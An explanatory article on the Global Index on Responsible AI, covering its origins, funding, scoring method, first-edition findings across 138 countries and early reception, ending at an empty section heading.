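# The Global Index on Responsible AI: how it scores countries, what its 2024 edition found, and how it was received

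## Who made the index, why, and who paid for it

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) ranks countries by what their governments, universities, companies and civil society groups do to make artificial intelligence respect human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in Cape Town, publishes it. The first edition came out in June 2024 and covers 138 countries and jurisdictions. The second followed in July 2026 and covers 135.

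GIRAI is a composite index. Its makers take many measurements of each country, decide how much each should count, and combine them into one score from 0 to 100. The United Nations' Human Development Index similarly combines measures of health, schooling and income. A single score makes countries easy to compare, but it also makes it easy to forget that people chose what went into it. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares these choices instead of the rankings: which indicators each index includes, how it groups them, and how it weights them. Justin Vaïsse, who founded the Paris Peace Forum and once built an index of his own, wrote in his foreword to Adams, Adeleke and colleagues' *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable* (2024), the Spanish version of the first-edition report, that every index is closer to a sausage factory than to a scientific protocol.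 He still thought GIRAI's method was sound, but his Forum had backed the project since 2022.

### The gap after the UNESCO Recommendation

In November 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first set of AI principles with worldwide backing. But it was not binding, and there was little comparable information on what governments did after adopting it. Information was scarcest for Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the Caribbean.

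Rachel Adams, who has led the index from the start, based the project on this gap. In *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adams (2022) proposed turning the Recommendation's values and policy areas into indicators and tying those indicators to existing human-rights law.

The index uses human rights as its basis, rather than one of the many existing lists of ethical principles, mainly because governments had already signed up to them. By Adams's count, more than 170 countries had ratified the core international texts, and seventy years of practice had helped define what the rights require and how to weigh one against another. She also discussed the standard objections. States often sign treaties without writing them into national law, which leaves nobody able to enforce them. Human-rights law has traditionally put duties on governments and few on companies, which is a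 serious gap where a multinational has more power than the government of the country it operates in. Post-colonial scholars also point to the Western history of rights and ask whom that history counted as human.

Her replies are uneven. On enforcement, she argued that AI ethics was mostly voluntary anyway and could borrow clearer duties from the human-rights system. On companies, she largely conceded the point and cited the UN's 2011 guiding principles on business and human rights as something to build on. On the post-colonial critique, she pointed to process, specifically leadership from the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and consultation with women's groups, Indigenous scholars and human-rights advocates.

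Adams wanted the ranking to be fair to poor countries as well. Human-rights law requires states to achieve social and economic rights step by step, within their means, and she proposed judging progress on AI the same way. The 2024 scores use a different adjustment, based on ratings of each country's institutions and freedoms.

### What counts as responsible AI

The first edition defines responsible AI as AI whose design, development, deployment and governance respect and protect all human rights and uphold the principles of AI ethics. The English wording, reproduced in ICTworks' *10 Takeaways* (2024), also applies this standard throughout a system's life cycle and value chain, and requires everyone involved in a country's AI to take responsibility for the human, social and environmental effects of their decisions.

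In September 2023 Adams gave a talk at the Information Law and Policy Centre (ILPC) in London, and ILPC's *Toward a Global Index for Measuring the State of Responsible AI* (2023) records an earlier definition, which focused instead on keeping people and the planet from harm and using AI for human development and democracy. Both versions followed consultations, largely with groups in the Global South. These groups wanted the definition to cover the full life cycle of AI and "human rights" to include labour, children's, environmental and collective rights alongside familiar ones such as privacy. They also wanted it to deal fully with private companies, but Adams and colleagues state that the first edition does not assess what large technology companies do in different parts of the world.

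Most other country rankings on AI have a different aim. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready governments are to use AI in policymaking and public services, and its 2025 edition covers 195 countries. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates how well equipped economies are to adopt AI, based on their digital infrastructure, workforce, capacity to innovate and regulation. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares the AI ecosystems of 36 countries with a tool called Global AI Vibrancy. A country could do well on any of these because it has good networks and skilled engineers, and still offer little to people when an automated system wrongly refuses them a benefit.

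The most similar index is the AI and Democratic Values Index, which rates countries on how far their AI policies and practices align with democratic values. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, it began with 30 countries and 12 metrics in 2021, three years before GIRAI's first scores. GIRAI's makers call theirs the first tool to set worldwide benchmarks for responsible AI, which is best read as a claim about reach, since the older index was already ranking countries on closely related grounds.

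### From Research ICT Africa to the Global Center

The project started at Research ICT Africa, a digital-policy think tank in Cape Town. In the earliest dated post under its *Global Index on Responsible AI* tag, from 30 November 2021, the organisation announced that it would lead an assessment of 100 countries. The following month, Adams and Buti Manamela, South Africa's deputy minister for higher education, science and innovation, presented the index at a side event of US President Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy. By then the target had grown to more than 120 countries, according to the Freight News article *New index measures responsible use of AI*, which also describes the index as an initiative of the Data for Development research network, with Research ICT Africa in the lead.

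In November 2022 the Paris Peace Forum, which promotes international cooperation, took the project into its Scale-Up programme for promising initiatives. Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022) describes the next phase, in which the team appointed an expert advisory committee, settled the framework and tested it in ten countries. This pilot was still running when Adams spoke in London in September 2023, but it had already shown that the questionnaire took longer to fill in than expected. She said the team would have to shorten it, though the version that went out still had 1,862 questions.

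Partner organisations date the start of the project to 2022. Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, states in *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI* that it launched the index in December 2022 with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Canada's public funder of research in developing countries. The East-West Management Institute (EWMI) lists the project as "2022 – Present" in *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*. These dates probably mark when each partner began contributing money or work. The announcements of late 2021 are firmer evidence for the start, and they fit Adams's remark at the 2024 launch that the index had taken three years, which Afadhali (2024) quotes in *South Africa Tops Africa On Responsible AI Use Index*.

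The index later moved from Research ICT Africa to the Global Center on AI Governance. Research ICT Africa's last post under the index's tag is from November 2023. Adams and Fola Adeleke, another author of the first-edition report, founded the Global Center in early 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). The new organisation introduced itself to the press on 16 May 2024. Its *Launch of a New Center on Equitable AI Governance* (2024) lists two projects that it would house, GIRAI and the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The index's core team already worked at the observatory.

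The index moved between November 2023 and May 2024. Under Adams's timetable, researchers were to gather data from November to February, so the handover happened during that work or soon after it. The project seems to have moved with its team, and Adams led it before and after the handover. The press release does not mention Research ICT Africa, but the first-edition report lists it among the partners.

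The index launched publicly on 13 June 2024, at the closing session of the Global Digital Development Forum. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN), one of the partners, describes the forum as an event of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID). *(Ir)Responsible AI* (2024), by TechChange, the company that organises the forum, reports that speakers from USAID and the Canadian government took part in the session. Both institutions had helped to pay for the index. Some coverage gives a later launch date because the Global Center on AI Governance issued its press release on 19 June, as its *Newsroom* shows.

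### Partners and the choice of countries

The index's small team in Cape Town could not read the AI policies of 138 countries in their original languages, so it worked through 11 regional hubs. The hubs checked that the indicators made sense locally, recruited and supervised a researcher for each country, and monitored data quality. The first-edition report lists 16 partners in all. Derechos Digitales worked in Latin America, Kenya's Local Development Research Institute in Africa, the Caribbean Open Institute in Jamaica, Birzeit University in Palestine, and LIRNEasia in Sri Lanka. BIRN led the research on ten countries in Southeast Europe, from Albania to Serbia.

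This network also determined which countries got into the ranking. The team included a country if it could hire a qualified researcher there, and it relied on its partners' existing contacts. Governments had no say, so a government that expected a poor score could not keep its country out, which is a strength in a human-rights ranking. However, the 138 countries were not chosen to represent the world, and a country may be missing only because the team found nobody to do the work. For the second edition, the Center replaced this reliance on contacts with an open call, which drew more than 1,000 applicants.

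### The funders

IDRC has supported the index since 2021. *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, IDRC's record of one grant it made jointly with Global Affairs Canada, lists 2,998,974 Canadian dollars over 27 months. That money also had to cover small grants for researchers in the Global South, so the first edition cost the Canadian funders less than the full amount. USAID gave a further grant. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* also reports support from France, through the Paris Peace Forum.

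In its 2024–2025 annual report, the Global Center thanks IDRC, the Canadian government and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for the first edition, but doesn't mention USAID. The first-edition report and IDRC both name USAID, and their account is probably more reliable because they are closer to the original grants.

In its press release for the second edition, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance names IDRC and the FCDO first as funders, with some further money from the Canadian government and the "International Development Bank of Latin America". The latter is probably CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, which the Center had earlier named as a partner. USAID is no longer among the funders named.

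Canada, the United States, France and the United Kingdom all helped fund an index that ranks them. The first-edition report carries the usual disclaimer that its views are not necessarily those of IDRC, the Canadian government or USAID. The team also published its country data for download, which is a more useful safeguard because anyone who suspects a score is too generous can check the evidence behind it.

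### An annual index that took two years

In 2024 the makers planned to publish GIRAI every year, with six more editions before the UN reviews its Sustainable Development Goals in 2030, but the second edition did not keep to that schedule.

| Second edition | Plan in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start of data collection | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| Period covered | 2 November 2023 to 1 November 2024 | 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 |
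| Publication | Early 2025 | July 2026 |

The revised date also slipped slightly. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025), issued that November to find someone to rebuild the index's website, still gave May 2026 as the due date. Financial Nigeria reports that the release took place in Cape Town on 8 July 2026.

The Center has not explained the delay in its accounts of the work. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a good deal of preparation, including consultations with regional experts, a revised framework, a new procedure for reviewing data and the open recruitment of researchers, but does not give any of this as the reason. The delay did make the two editions easier to compare in one respect, because each now covers about two years of government activity. Under the original plan, one would have covered twelve months and the other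 twenty-four.

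## How the first edition turned evidence into country scores

For the first edition, one researcher in each of the 138 countries filled in a questionnaire. It had 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 subjects that the index calls thematic areas, according to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, the English version of the first-edition report (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024). If every researcher answered every question, the team had about 257,000 answers to reduce to 138 scores.

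It did this in four steps:

1. The team scored each country from 0 to 100 in every thematic area, separately for three kinds of evidence, or pillars: government frameworks, government actions and non-state actors.
2. It averaged the 19 area scores within each pillar, which gave three pillar scores per country.
3. It adjusted the pillar scores with a coefficient, a correction built from outside ratings of the country's institutions and freedoms.
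4. It multiplied each pillar score by a weight and added up the results.

### Collecting and checking the evidence

The questions covered conditions in place and action under way between 1 November 2021 and 1 November 2023, leaving later developments for the second edition.

The answers then went through two rounds of review. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) describes its role as a regional hub. It supervised researchers in 15 Asian countries and approved or rejected their questionnaires against a set of guidelines. Only approved questionnaires went on to the reviewers, and LIRNEasia then helped the researchers address the reviewers' comments.

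Even so, a country's score depended heavily on what one person could find. IDRC counts 160 researchers across the project, so few countries can have had more than one. A reviewer can reject an unsupported answer, but will find it harder to notice a ministry's programme that the researcher missed. Governments that publish little will also tend to look less active than they are. Adams and colleagues accept part of this, writing that data availability limits any index and that cultural and political biases can leave some subjects incompletely covered.

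The case for local researchers is still strong. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the methodology for the second edition, cites local researchers' knowledge of their countries' legal systems, policymaking and civil society.

### Thematic areas and pillars

The 19 thematic areas fall into three groups, which the index calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Thematic areas | Number |
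|---|---|---|
| Human rights and AI | Children's rights; gender equality; bias and unfair discrimination; cultural and linguistic diversity; labour protection and right to work; data protection and privacy; public participation and awareness | 7 |
| Responsible AI governance | Access to remedy and redress; human oversight and determination; impact assessments; national AI policy; proportionality and do no harm; public procurement; responsibility and accountability; safety, accuracy and reliability; transparency and explainability | 9 |
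| Responsible AI capacities | Competition authorities; public sector skills development; international cooperation | 3 |

Every area has the same three pillars, illustrated here with examples from cultural and linguistic diversity. Government frameworks are national or federal laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines, binding or not, that address AI in the area. One example is Slovenia's national AI programme, which promotes AI in the Slovene language. Government actions are steps to develop or carry out a framework, or government initiatives that serve the same purpose without one. For instance, Mexico's Ministry of Culture works on Woolaroo, a project that uses machine learning to help preserve endangered languages such as Tepehua. Non-state actors are universities, civil society organisations and companies that work on AI in the area, such as the AI Forum of New Zealand,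 which set up a Māori advisory panel.

Because the definition is limited to the "national or federal" level, a law passed by a US state or a Canadian province adds nothing to its country's score, however strict it is.

According to Adeleke and colleagues, the first edition treated draft laws as government actions. Brazil's 2023 AI bill would have counted as an action, and as a framework only once it passed. The first edition also assessed only one government action per area, so a government with five programmes on children's rights had no advantage over a government with one.

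The non-state category was very broad. In *Responsible AI R&D Thematic Area Narrative*, Adams and Stone (2025) give researchers guidance on research and development, an area outside the 19. They list trade unions, media, lobby groups and private military companies as possible non-state actors. Their example is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose work on military AI had support from the European Commission, so public money evidently did not disqualify an organisation.

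### The coefficient

Researchers can find the text of a law far more easily than they can find out whether anyone enforces it, so the index's makers used the coefficient, which draws on six ratings. Four come from the World Bank and cover rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness and control of corruption. The other two cover freedom of expression and belief, and freedom to form associations and organise. They come from Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. The World Bank ratings presumably adjust the two government pillars and the Freedom House ratings the non-state pillar, since Adams and colleagues say they wanted to reflect how effective governments are and how independently non-state actors can work.

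The first-edition report does not include the formula. It refers readers to the index's website for the full method, and Adeleke and colleagues cite a separate 2024 methodology document.

The published scores give some idea of how large the adjustment was, at least for non-state actors. The Netherlands' score of 91.23 on this pillar is 52/57 as a percentage, Ireland's 63.16 is 36/57, Chile's 36.84 is 21/57 and New Zealand's 12.28 is 7/57. Three kinds of non-state actor in 19 areas make 57 combinations, so the team seems to have counted whether universities, civil society and companies were each active in each area. The coefficient does not seem to have lowered these four countries' scores. The scores of Japan, Slovenia and South Africa fit counts of 34, 18 and 40 out of 57, each reduced by about 2.35%.

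Egypt scored 0.62. One kind of actor working in one area would be worth 1.75 points in the Netherlands, so if the same counting rule applied to Egypt, the coefficient removed at least 64% of its points. This inference rests on a handful of scores, but it suggests that the coefficient made little difference to some countries and a very large difference to others.

The most obvious objection is that none of the six ratings is about AI. The World Bank defines regulatory quality as perceptions of a government's ability to make policies that promote private sector development, so a reputation for good business regulation can raise a country's score on an index of human rights. The rule of law rating is easier to defend because it covers courts and the police, and someone harmed by an automated decision may well need a working court. But a general rating cannot show whether a weak state has a competent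 AI regulator or whether a strong state enforces its AI rules.

The coefficient also fits poorly with Adams's original plan to judge each country's progress within its means. Poorer countries tend to have lower institutional ratings, so they lose points for conditions that no AI ministry can fix in two years. The makers included the adjustment to put the evidence in context and reflect more precisely how effective it is in each country. That makes sense if the score is meant to estimate effects, but less so if it is meant to credit effort, and the first-edition report also describes the result as a comparison of countries' efforts.

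Researchers who compare final scores with the rule of law will also find a link that the coefficient partly created, so they need the scores before adjustment to study the relationship properly. *Unpacking AI's Human Rights Challenges*, a series of follow-up briefs from the Global Center on AI Governance, includes one on the relationship between the rule of law and AI governance. The second edition dropped the coefficient and scored such ratings separately.

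### The weights

The core team set the pillar weights in what Adeleke and colleagues call a "budget allocation exercise". Each participant divided 100 points among the pillars, considering how relevant each was to responsible AI and to policy, and how reliable its data were. Frameworks and actions together received 80% of the weight, and non-state actors received 20%.

The published scores show how the 80% was divided. They fit weights of 40% for frameworks, 40% for actions and 20% for non-state actors. For the Netherlands, which came first, the calculation is:

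0.4 × 74.33 + 0.4 × 95.46 + 0.2 × 91.23 = 86.16

The same weights reproduce the totals of three very different countries in the score table published by Adams and colleagues.

| Country | Rank | Frameworks (40%) | Actions (40%) | Non-state actors (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1 | 74.33 | 95.46 | 91.23 | 86.16 |
| Japan | 12 | 28.86 | 72.54 | 58.25 | 52.21 |
| Slovenia | 13 | 68.89 | 39.63 | 30.84 | 49.58 |
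| South Africa | 42 | 3.26 | 31.50 | 68.53 | 27.61 |

Japan and Slovenia rank next to each other, although Japan's government did a lot with few formal rules, while Slovenia had the rules but much less activity. Adams and colleagues use this pair to argue that there are many pathways to responsible AI, and they advise governments to use their separate pillar scores to see where to improve.

South Africa is a more extreme case. Its non-state score was the sixth highest of the 138 countries and made up about half of its total. Its framework score was close to zero, at 3.26 across all 19 areas. Full marks for a framework in just one area add 5.3 points to the framework pillar before adjustment.

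If the core team had used equal weights rather than favoring government activity, South Africa would have scored 34.43 instead of 27.61, Japan would have gained about one point, and Slovenia would have lost about three. The team had reason to give governments more weight because governments make the laws, but another group of experts could reasonably have settled on 60% or 70%.

The decision to add the pillars up matters even more for South Africa. In a weighted sum, a high score in one pillar fully makes up for a low score in another. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the pillar scores together after raising each to the power of its weight, gives countries with uneven pillar scores a lower result than the weighted sum does. On that method South Africa would fall to about 14.9, while Japan and Slovenia would score about 48 and 47. Whether that is fairer depends on whether active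 universities can substitute for missing laws, since universities can expose a harmful system but cannot order a ministry to switch it off.

The makers appear to have weighted the 19 areas equally, with no separate weights for the dimensions, and the published totals fit this. Each dimension therefore counts in proportion to its number of areas: 9/19 for governance (47%), 7/19 for human rights (37%) and 3/19 for capacities (16%). With these weights, the Netherlands' scores of 91.12 on governance, 78.74 on human rights and 88.59 on capacities give its total of 86.16.

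Human rights therefore make up a little over a third of the score, although the index is founded on them. Their role is larger than this share suggests, because access to remedy and impact assessments also protect rights but are counted under governance. The share depends on how the index's makers divided the subject into areas. Splitting gender equality into two areas, for example, would have given human rights more weight even if nobody had judged them more important.

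The dimension scores also need to be used with care. In *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024), IDFI, the Georgian partner organisation that oversaw 12 countries, reports that Georgia scored 17.20 on human rights, 11.03 on governance and 20.60 on capacities. With equal weights for the areas, these scores would give a total of 14.81. Georgia's published total is 17.83, which fits only if the governance and capacities scores are swapped. IDFI attributes the 11.03 mainly to Georgia's lack of a national AI policy, so it probably mistook the capacities score for the governance score.

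### Activity and quality

Georgia also shows that the framework score says little about what a framework does. Georgia scored 28.30 on that pillar, close to Japan's 28.86. According to IDFI, Georgia's score came largely from two documents. One is an order from the head of the National Bank on managing the risks of statistical and AI models, which applies only to the financial sector but addresses five of the nine governance areas. The other is a data protection law that lets people contest automated decisions but does not mention AI by name.

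Both documents offer real protection, and a binding rule for banks may do more good than a vague national strategy. But the first edition scored frameworks mainly on whether they existed and how enforceable they were, which it judged from the type of document. It took little account of how much of the economy a rule covered, or whether the rule had a budget or a body to carry it out.

The first-edition report lists the quality and performance of frameworks, government actions and non-state initiatives among the things the index does not measure. The index uses government actions and the outside ratings as stand-ins for how well frameworks perform. This is plausible, since a government that has started to carry out a policy is probably more serious about it than one that has only published it. However, an action could itself be just a draft law or a new committee.

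The scores do not show whether government policies and initiatives worked, although the Global Center on AI Governance's launch statement of June 2024 says the index measures their "effectiveness". Nobody checked whether an impact assessment had stopped a harmful system, or whether anyone had won compensation under a redress rule.

The index did not assess the conduct of large technology companies, so it could not deduct points for a harmful product. A company could still raise its country's score, because private firms working on responsible AI counted as non-state actors. The index also did not measure how far the AI systems in a country met responsible AI standards in their design and use. A government could therefore earn points for its guidelines on fair algorithms while one of its agencies used an unfair algorithm.

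## What the first edition found in 138 countries

Most countries scored very low. Of the 138, 92 (67%) scored 25 or lower on a scale of 0 to 100, and half scored below 12. Another 34 scored between 25 and 50, and ten between 50 and 75. Only the Netherlands, with 86.16, and Germany, with 82.77, scored above 75.

The scores reflect where countries stood at the start of November 2023, when the two-year evidence period ended. Later laws did not count, including the EU's AI Act, which is dated 13 June 2024.

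### Regions

The score table in the Spanish version of the report by Adams and colleagues gives this picture by region:

| Region | Countries | Above 50 | Above 25 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 7 | 23 | Netherlands, 86.16 |
| North America | 3 | 2 | 2 | United States, 72.81 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 3 | 11 | Australia, 56.22 |
| Middle East | 9 | 0 | 5 | United Arab Emirates, 44.66 |
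| South and Central America | 14 | 0 | 4 | Brazil, 44.42 |
| Africa | 41 | 0 | 1 | South Africa, 27.61 |
| Caribbean | 9 | 0 | 0 | Dominican Republic, 23.18 |

All twelve countries that scored above 50 are rich. South Africa ranked first in Africa but 42nd overall. Morocco, Benin and Senegal were the next highest in Africa, with between 20 and 23 points. Nigeria came 80th with 7.21, though it leads the continent in the second edition, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*. The median African country scored 2.25, and 16 of the 20 lowest-ranked countries are African.

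Some of this gap comes from the coefficient, which lowers the scores of countries with weak institutions. But the coefficient is unlikely to explain why 26 of the 41 African countries scored zero for government frameworks. A zero means researchers found nothing to credit in any of the 19 thematic areas. Across the index, 53 countries scored zero on this pillar.

Adams and colleagues name Africa as the region that needs the most support, followed by the Caribbean, but note that governments can be expected to give AI governance a low priority where people use little AI. That seems fair, but the index does not measure how much AI a country uses, so readers cannot tell whether a low-scoring government neglected AI governance or had little AI to govern.

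### National strategies

In most of the countries, a national AI strategy was the main government framework on AI, and sometimes the only one. About 54 countries (39%) had such a strategy. Most of the strategies were not enforceable, and few included a broad range of responsible AI principles.

Adams and colleagues sum this up as "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI". Their main evidence is the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50. Of these, 27 (79%) had a national strategy, but as a group they were still far from showing that they could ensure responsible AI.

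The same numbers also suggest that countries with strategies tended to score higher. At most 27 of the 92 countries in the lowest band (29%) had one, compared with 79% in the band above. The link is partly automatic because national AI policy is itself a thematic area. However, one area can add only about 5.3 points to a country's total, so the countries with strategies must also have done more in other areas, or their strategies must have covered several areas at once. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan, which is that a strategy alone leaves most of the 19 areas uncovered.

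*AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), the press release from the Global Center on AI Governance, says that AI governance was "falling short of ensuring responsible AI deployment", although the index did not measure deployment.

### Impact assessments, redress and procurement

Few governments had rules for checking an AI system's possible harms or for helping people it had harmed. Frameworks in 43 countries provided for impact assessments. Frameworks in 35 covered redress, which includes complaints, correction of errors and compensation, and 24 countries had a framework on public procurement of AI.

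These counts include guidelines and strategies as well as laws. A strategy that mentions redress doesn't give anyone a right to it, so people in the 35 countries could not necessarily claim compensation. Two of the three countries that Adams and colleagues highlight here were still debating the relevant laws. The Philippines had a bill that would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, and get prompt human help if a system malfunctioned. Brazil's national strategy stressed impact assessments, but the bill with a dedicated section on them had not passed.

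Chile, the third country, had gone further with a more modest tool. Its national AI policy set the goals of training officials to buy AI and putting ethical principles into contracts. The government then published standard bidding documents for algorithm and AI projects, which ask suppliers to:

- use models with statistical measures of fairness;
- propose extra data protection measures;
- analyse their systems for bias.

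A government can do this without waiting for parliament to pass an AI law, because a supplier that wants the contract has to accept the terms. However, the terms bind only companies that sell to the state. Chile followed this up on 7 December 2023, five weeks too late for the first edition, with a procurement directive whose title describes its contents as recommendations. According to the second-edition report, the directive covers the whole process from defining the problem to managing the contract, and includes auditing of algorithms.

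### Safety and work

On technical safety, 34 countries had a framework and 38 had taken some government action. Many had done both, so about 50 countries (36%) had done at least one. Adams and colleagues say the 34 frameworks are in place "to enforce" technical standards, but their two national examples are weaker than that. The United Arab Emirates had published ethics principles that call for testing systems in unexpected circumstances. Ireland had a roadmap that explains why AI standards matter and what industry would need in order to follow them.

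Adams and colleagues separate binding laws from other frameworks only for labour. Of the 33 countries with a framework on labour protection and the right to work, only seven had an enforceable law, while the other 26 had strategies, policies or guidelines. Frameworks were most common in Europe and the Middle East, where about half of the countries had one, compared with only four of the 41 African countries. Adams and colleagues also state that efforts to retrain workers came without sufficient protection for them, but give no figures.

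Portugal, for example, has binding rules on AI at work. Since April 2023, its labour code has allowed collective agreements between employers and unions to cover the use of AI. It also gives workers a right to equal treatment when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and union representatives a right to see all the parameters and criteria used in those decisions.

The last of these probably matters most in practice. A worker who gets fewer shifts than a colleague usually cannot tell whether an algorithm was responsible, let alone whether it discriminated. With access to the criteria, a union can look for a pattern across the workforce and use the first provision to bargain over it. Workers without an active union benefit much less from the change.

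Greece gave the task to employers instead. A 2022 law covering hiring, evaluation and digital platforms requires them to carry out impact assessments to protect employees' rights, and the labour inspectorate can penalise those that do not comply. The law protects workers without a union, but it relies on employers to assess their own systems and on the inspectorate to check.

Croatia also changed its labour law in 2022, adding a chapter on platform work that requires human involvement in automated decisions. It still scored only 23.58 overall, in the lowest band. Because the overall score averages 19 subjects, a strong law on one of them can do a lot for the people it covers but barely affect the score.

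### Governments and non-state actors

On several subjects, universities, civil society groups and companies were active in more countries than governments were. The gap was widest on cultural and linguistic diversity and on gender.

| Thematic area | Countries with a framework | Countries with a government action | Countries with a non-state actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfair discrimination | 40 | 41 | 66 |
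| Labour protection and right to work | 33 | 39 | 64 |
| Children's rights | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| Cultural and linguistic diversity | 26 | 31 | 72 |
| Gender equality | 24 | 37 | 67 |

Thirty-seven governments, six of them in Africa, had taken some action on gender, but non-state actors were working on it in 67 countries. Civil society groups accounted for 54 initiatives and academic institutions for 45. In one of the academic initiatives, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya studied gender bias in AI assistants and its possible effects on African women. The centre warned that countries could import such biases with foreign technology, and argued for including more women in AI design.

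Only one African country had a framework on cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, but non-state actors were working on the issue in 16.

Adams and colleagues conclude that universities and civil society are filling critical gaps. Their researchers found more than 500 academic institutions, 400 civil society organisations and 350 private companies working on responsible AI. The comparison with governments is not quite even, because a country has one national government and may have hundreds of universities, charities and companies. Work by any one of them, even a single research report, could put the country in the last column. The Kenyan study may well influence policy, but it does not give anyone the protection that a law would.

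Children's rights are the exception. Non-state actors were working on them in only 39 countries, barely more than the 36 where governments had acted. Where governments did little for children, other organisations often did not make up for it.

### Why international cooperation scored highest

International cooperation was the highest-scoring thematic area in every region. Much of this result seems to come from a single event, the joint adoption of the UNESCO Recommendation, which fell in the first month of the evidence period. Most countries scored highly by citing their adoption of the Recommendation and their commitment to supporting the tools for putting it into practice.

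Countries also cited other work, such as the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It had 29 members at the time, too few to explain high scores in most of the 138 countries.

Twelve countries got all their points from government actions in the capacities dimension. They are the bottom six (Liberia, Myanmar, Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and South Sudan) and Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, the Gambia, Honduras, Guinea and Mali.

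These points most likely came from the UNESCO Recommendation, although this can't be confirmed from the published table, which does not give scores for each area. The dimension's other two areas are competition authorities, which scored lowest of all, and public sector skills, and it is unlikely that Afghanistan and South Sudan had both been training their officials in responsible AI. None of the 138 countries scored zero on government actions or on capacities, although 32 scored zero on the governance dimension, so almost every government must have had at least one easy source of points.

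IDFI, the Georgian partner, supports this reading. It reports that all 138 countries adhere to the Recommendation and that this partly explains Georgia's relatively good result on capacities. The number cannot be exactly right, since Taiwan and Kosovo are not UNESCO members. Both still earned points on capacities, so there were other ways to earn them.

The credit added little to a country's score. The nine lowest-ranked of the twelve countries had total scores between 0.47 and 0.75. If they all got the same credit for the same action, the coefficient would explain the differences between their scores. Honduras would then rank eleven places above South Sudan because of its institutions rather than anything related to AI.

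This weakens the conclusions people have drawn from the result. Adams and colleagues call UNESCO's work the main mechanism for building countries' capacity in responsible AI. Naser Faruqui, a director at IDRC, said a key finding was that international cooperation is essential for promoting responsible AI. Both may be right, but a government can vote for an international text without acting on it, and the low scores elsewhere in the index suggest that many did. The second edition limits when an international framework can count for a country, to avoid rewarding commitments that have not led to real protection.

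### "Nearly 6 billion" people

According to the first-edition report, nearly 6 billion people live in countries without adequate measures to protect or promote their human rights in the context of AI. This figure is the total population of the countries that scored 50 or less.

The report's own population chart gives a higher number, about 6.26 billion, with 2,505 million people in the lowest band and 3,751 million in the next. The English version also mistakenly gives 729 million people for both the 50–75 band and the band above 75. The second figure cannot be right, because the Netherlands and Germany together have only about 100 million people. The Spanish version gives 101 million, so the English figure is probably a copying error. It does not affect the claim about 6 billion.

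The choice of 50 as the cut-off matters far more. India scored 38.51 and China 35.30, and with about 1.4 billion people each, they account for roughly three-quarters of the population in the 25–50 band. If the cut-off were 25, the number of people counted as lacking adequate protection would fall to 2.5 billion. Adams and colleagues do not explain why 50 points should count as adequate, and nothing in the scoring method makes that number special.

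It also produces odd results. Portugal scored 49.44, just below the line, so its people count as lacking adequate measures despite its labour code. Japan's people count as having them because Japan scored 52.21, even though its score for government frameworks was less than half of Portugal's. The claim is better read as meaning that most people live in countries where governments and others had done little across the 19 areas. That is still a serious finding, and it does not depend on the exact line.

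Claims about the top band need even more care, because only two countries, the Netherlands and Germany, scored above 75. Ireland just missed it with 74.98. Adams and colleagues report, for example, that countries in this band performed well on redress, but that performance fell significantly among countries below it. Redress counts toward the total, so countries with very high totals were always likely to do well on it. The same problem affects the finding that commitment to gender equality declines as countries' overall scores decline.

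### Recommendations

Adams and colleagues give each score band its own advice:

| Score | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Above 75 | Use influence to promote international cooperation; adopt enforceable laws on AI and human rights |
| 50–75 | Provide ways to get redress; adopt technical safety standards |
| 25–50 | Protect workers' and children's rights; strengthen the role of civil society |
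| 0–25 | Adopt or update data protection laws; require impact assessments; train public officials |

The advice for the lowest band is a sensible starting point, since a data protection law is useful even in a country with little AI. It is less clear why only the top band gets the general call for enforceable laws on AI and human rights. The lack of enforceable rules was one of the main findings for countries at every level, and the two countries that get this advice needed it less than most.

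Basing advice on total scores also hides the differences between pillars. Costa Rica and Latvia came 44th and 45th, with 27.05 and 26.74 points, so they get the same advice. But Costa Rica scored 58.29 for government actions and zero for frameworks, so it needs to turn its programmes into rules. Latvia scored 45.65 for frameworks and only 12.00 for actions, so it needs to carry out the rules it already has.

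## How the index was received and what the 2026 edition changed

According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), data from the index's first edition informed Colombia's draft AI policy and Kenya's draft AI strategy for 2025–2030. EWMI makes the same claim, but it is a partner in the index, so its account isn't independent. A government can also cite a ranking to support something it already planned to do.

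### Who used the first edition

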